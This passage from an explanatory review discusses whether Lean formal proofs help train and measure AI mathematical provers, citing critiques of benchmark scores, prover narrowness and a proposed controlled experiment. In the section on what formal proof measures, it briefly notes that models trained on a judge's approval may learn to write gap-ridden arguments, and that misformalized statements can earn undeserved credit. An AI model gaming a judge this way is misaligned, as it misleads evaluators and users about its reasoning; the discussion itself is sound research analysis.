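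Aristotle's work on the disputed formal version of Erdős Problem 124 is a better example of Lean guiding a search, since Aristotle builds its proofs in Lean. Lean's feedback guided the agents throughout Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, but the main mathematical ideas were already known.

To determine Lean's role in a discovery, researchers would need a record of the search that shows when the main idea appeared and what the agents had compiled by then. *From Solvers to Research* distinguishes three ways to reproduce such a result: compiling the final Lean proof again, running the search again, and having a mathematician reconstruct the argument independently.

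### The dispute over what formal proof measures

De Moura, who has an interest in Lean's success, calls machine-checkable proofs an "unfakeable evaluation metric". It is much harder to get a flawed proof past Lean's kernel than to get a flawed ordinary-language argument past a human or AI judge. The judge can miss a gap in the argument, and a model trained on the judge's approval may learn to write arguments with such gaps.

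*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the paper on ByteDance's later prover, considers why formal proving is still worth pursuing if models can write rigorous proofs in ordinary language with much less effort. It argues that Lean gives a model an environment in which it can explore, learn from experience and train at large scale with feedback that is always reliable. This argument is about training, so it would hold even if Lean scores were a poor measure of general ability.

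Yuan and colleagues argue that the score is a poor measure. A failed proof can mean that the model didn't know a theorem, reasoned badly, or couldn't write the argument in Lean, and the score doesn't distinguish these. A success is also ambiguous. Some of the successful proofs they examined were short because Mathlib already contained a result close to the target theorem.

Yu and colleagues found signs of narrow skill in the provers they tested. With 32 attempts per problem, the first Goedel-Prover proved 50% of the undergraduate algebra problems in FormalMATH but only 5.2% of the calculus problems and none in discrete mathematics. A sample of its training problems was 68% algebra and applied mathematics. They also examined 100 failed proofs from each of five provers and found that 43% to 78%, depending on the prover, misused automatic tactics, for example by choosing a wrong witness and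 leaving an automatic tactic to finish the proof.

Srinivasan and Patawar say it is unclear how well provers trained on competition problems and a fixed version of Mathlib generalize, and TaoBench gives a concrete reason for doubt. Conversely, *From Solvers to Research* cautions that higher scores on ordinary-language problems don't by themselves show that a model can write formal proofs.

These criticisms are mostly about small specialised provers. The strongest systems now use general-purpose models, which also do well outside Lean. This weakens the claim that Lean training produces general ability, because much of these systems' ability may have come from elsewhere. Lean results can also still mislead users, because a model can get credit for proving the wrong theorem if the statement is misformalized.

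The argument about training has better support than the argument about measurement, mainly because of the LeanPRM experiment, but the missing control in that experiment leaves the main question open. Someone could train two copies of a model on the same theorems, one rewarded by Lean and the other by a good language-model judge, and have mathematicians grade both models' ordinary-language proofs. If the copy trained with Lean made fewer errors, that would be direct evidence that training with checkable proofs makes reasoning outside Lean more reliable.
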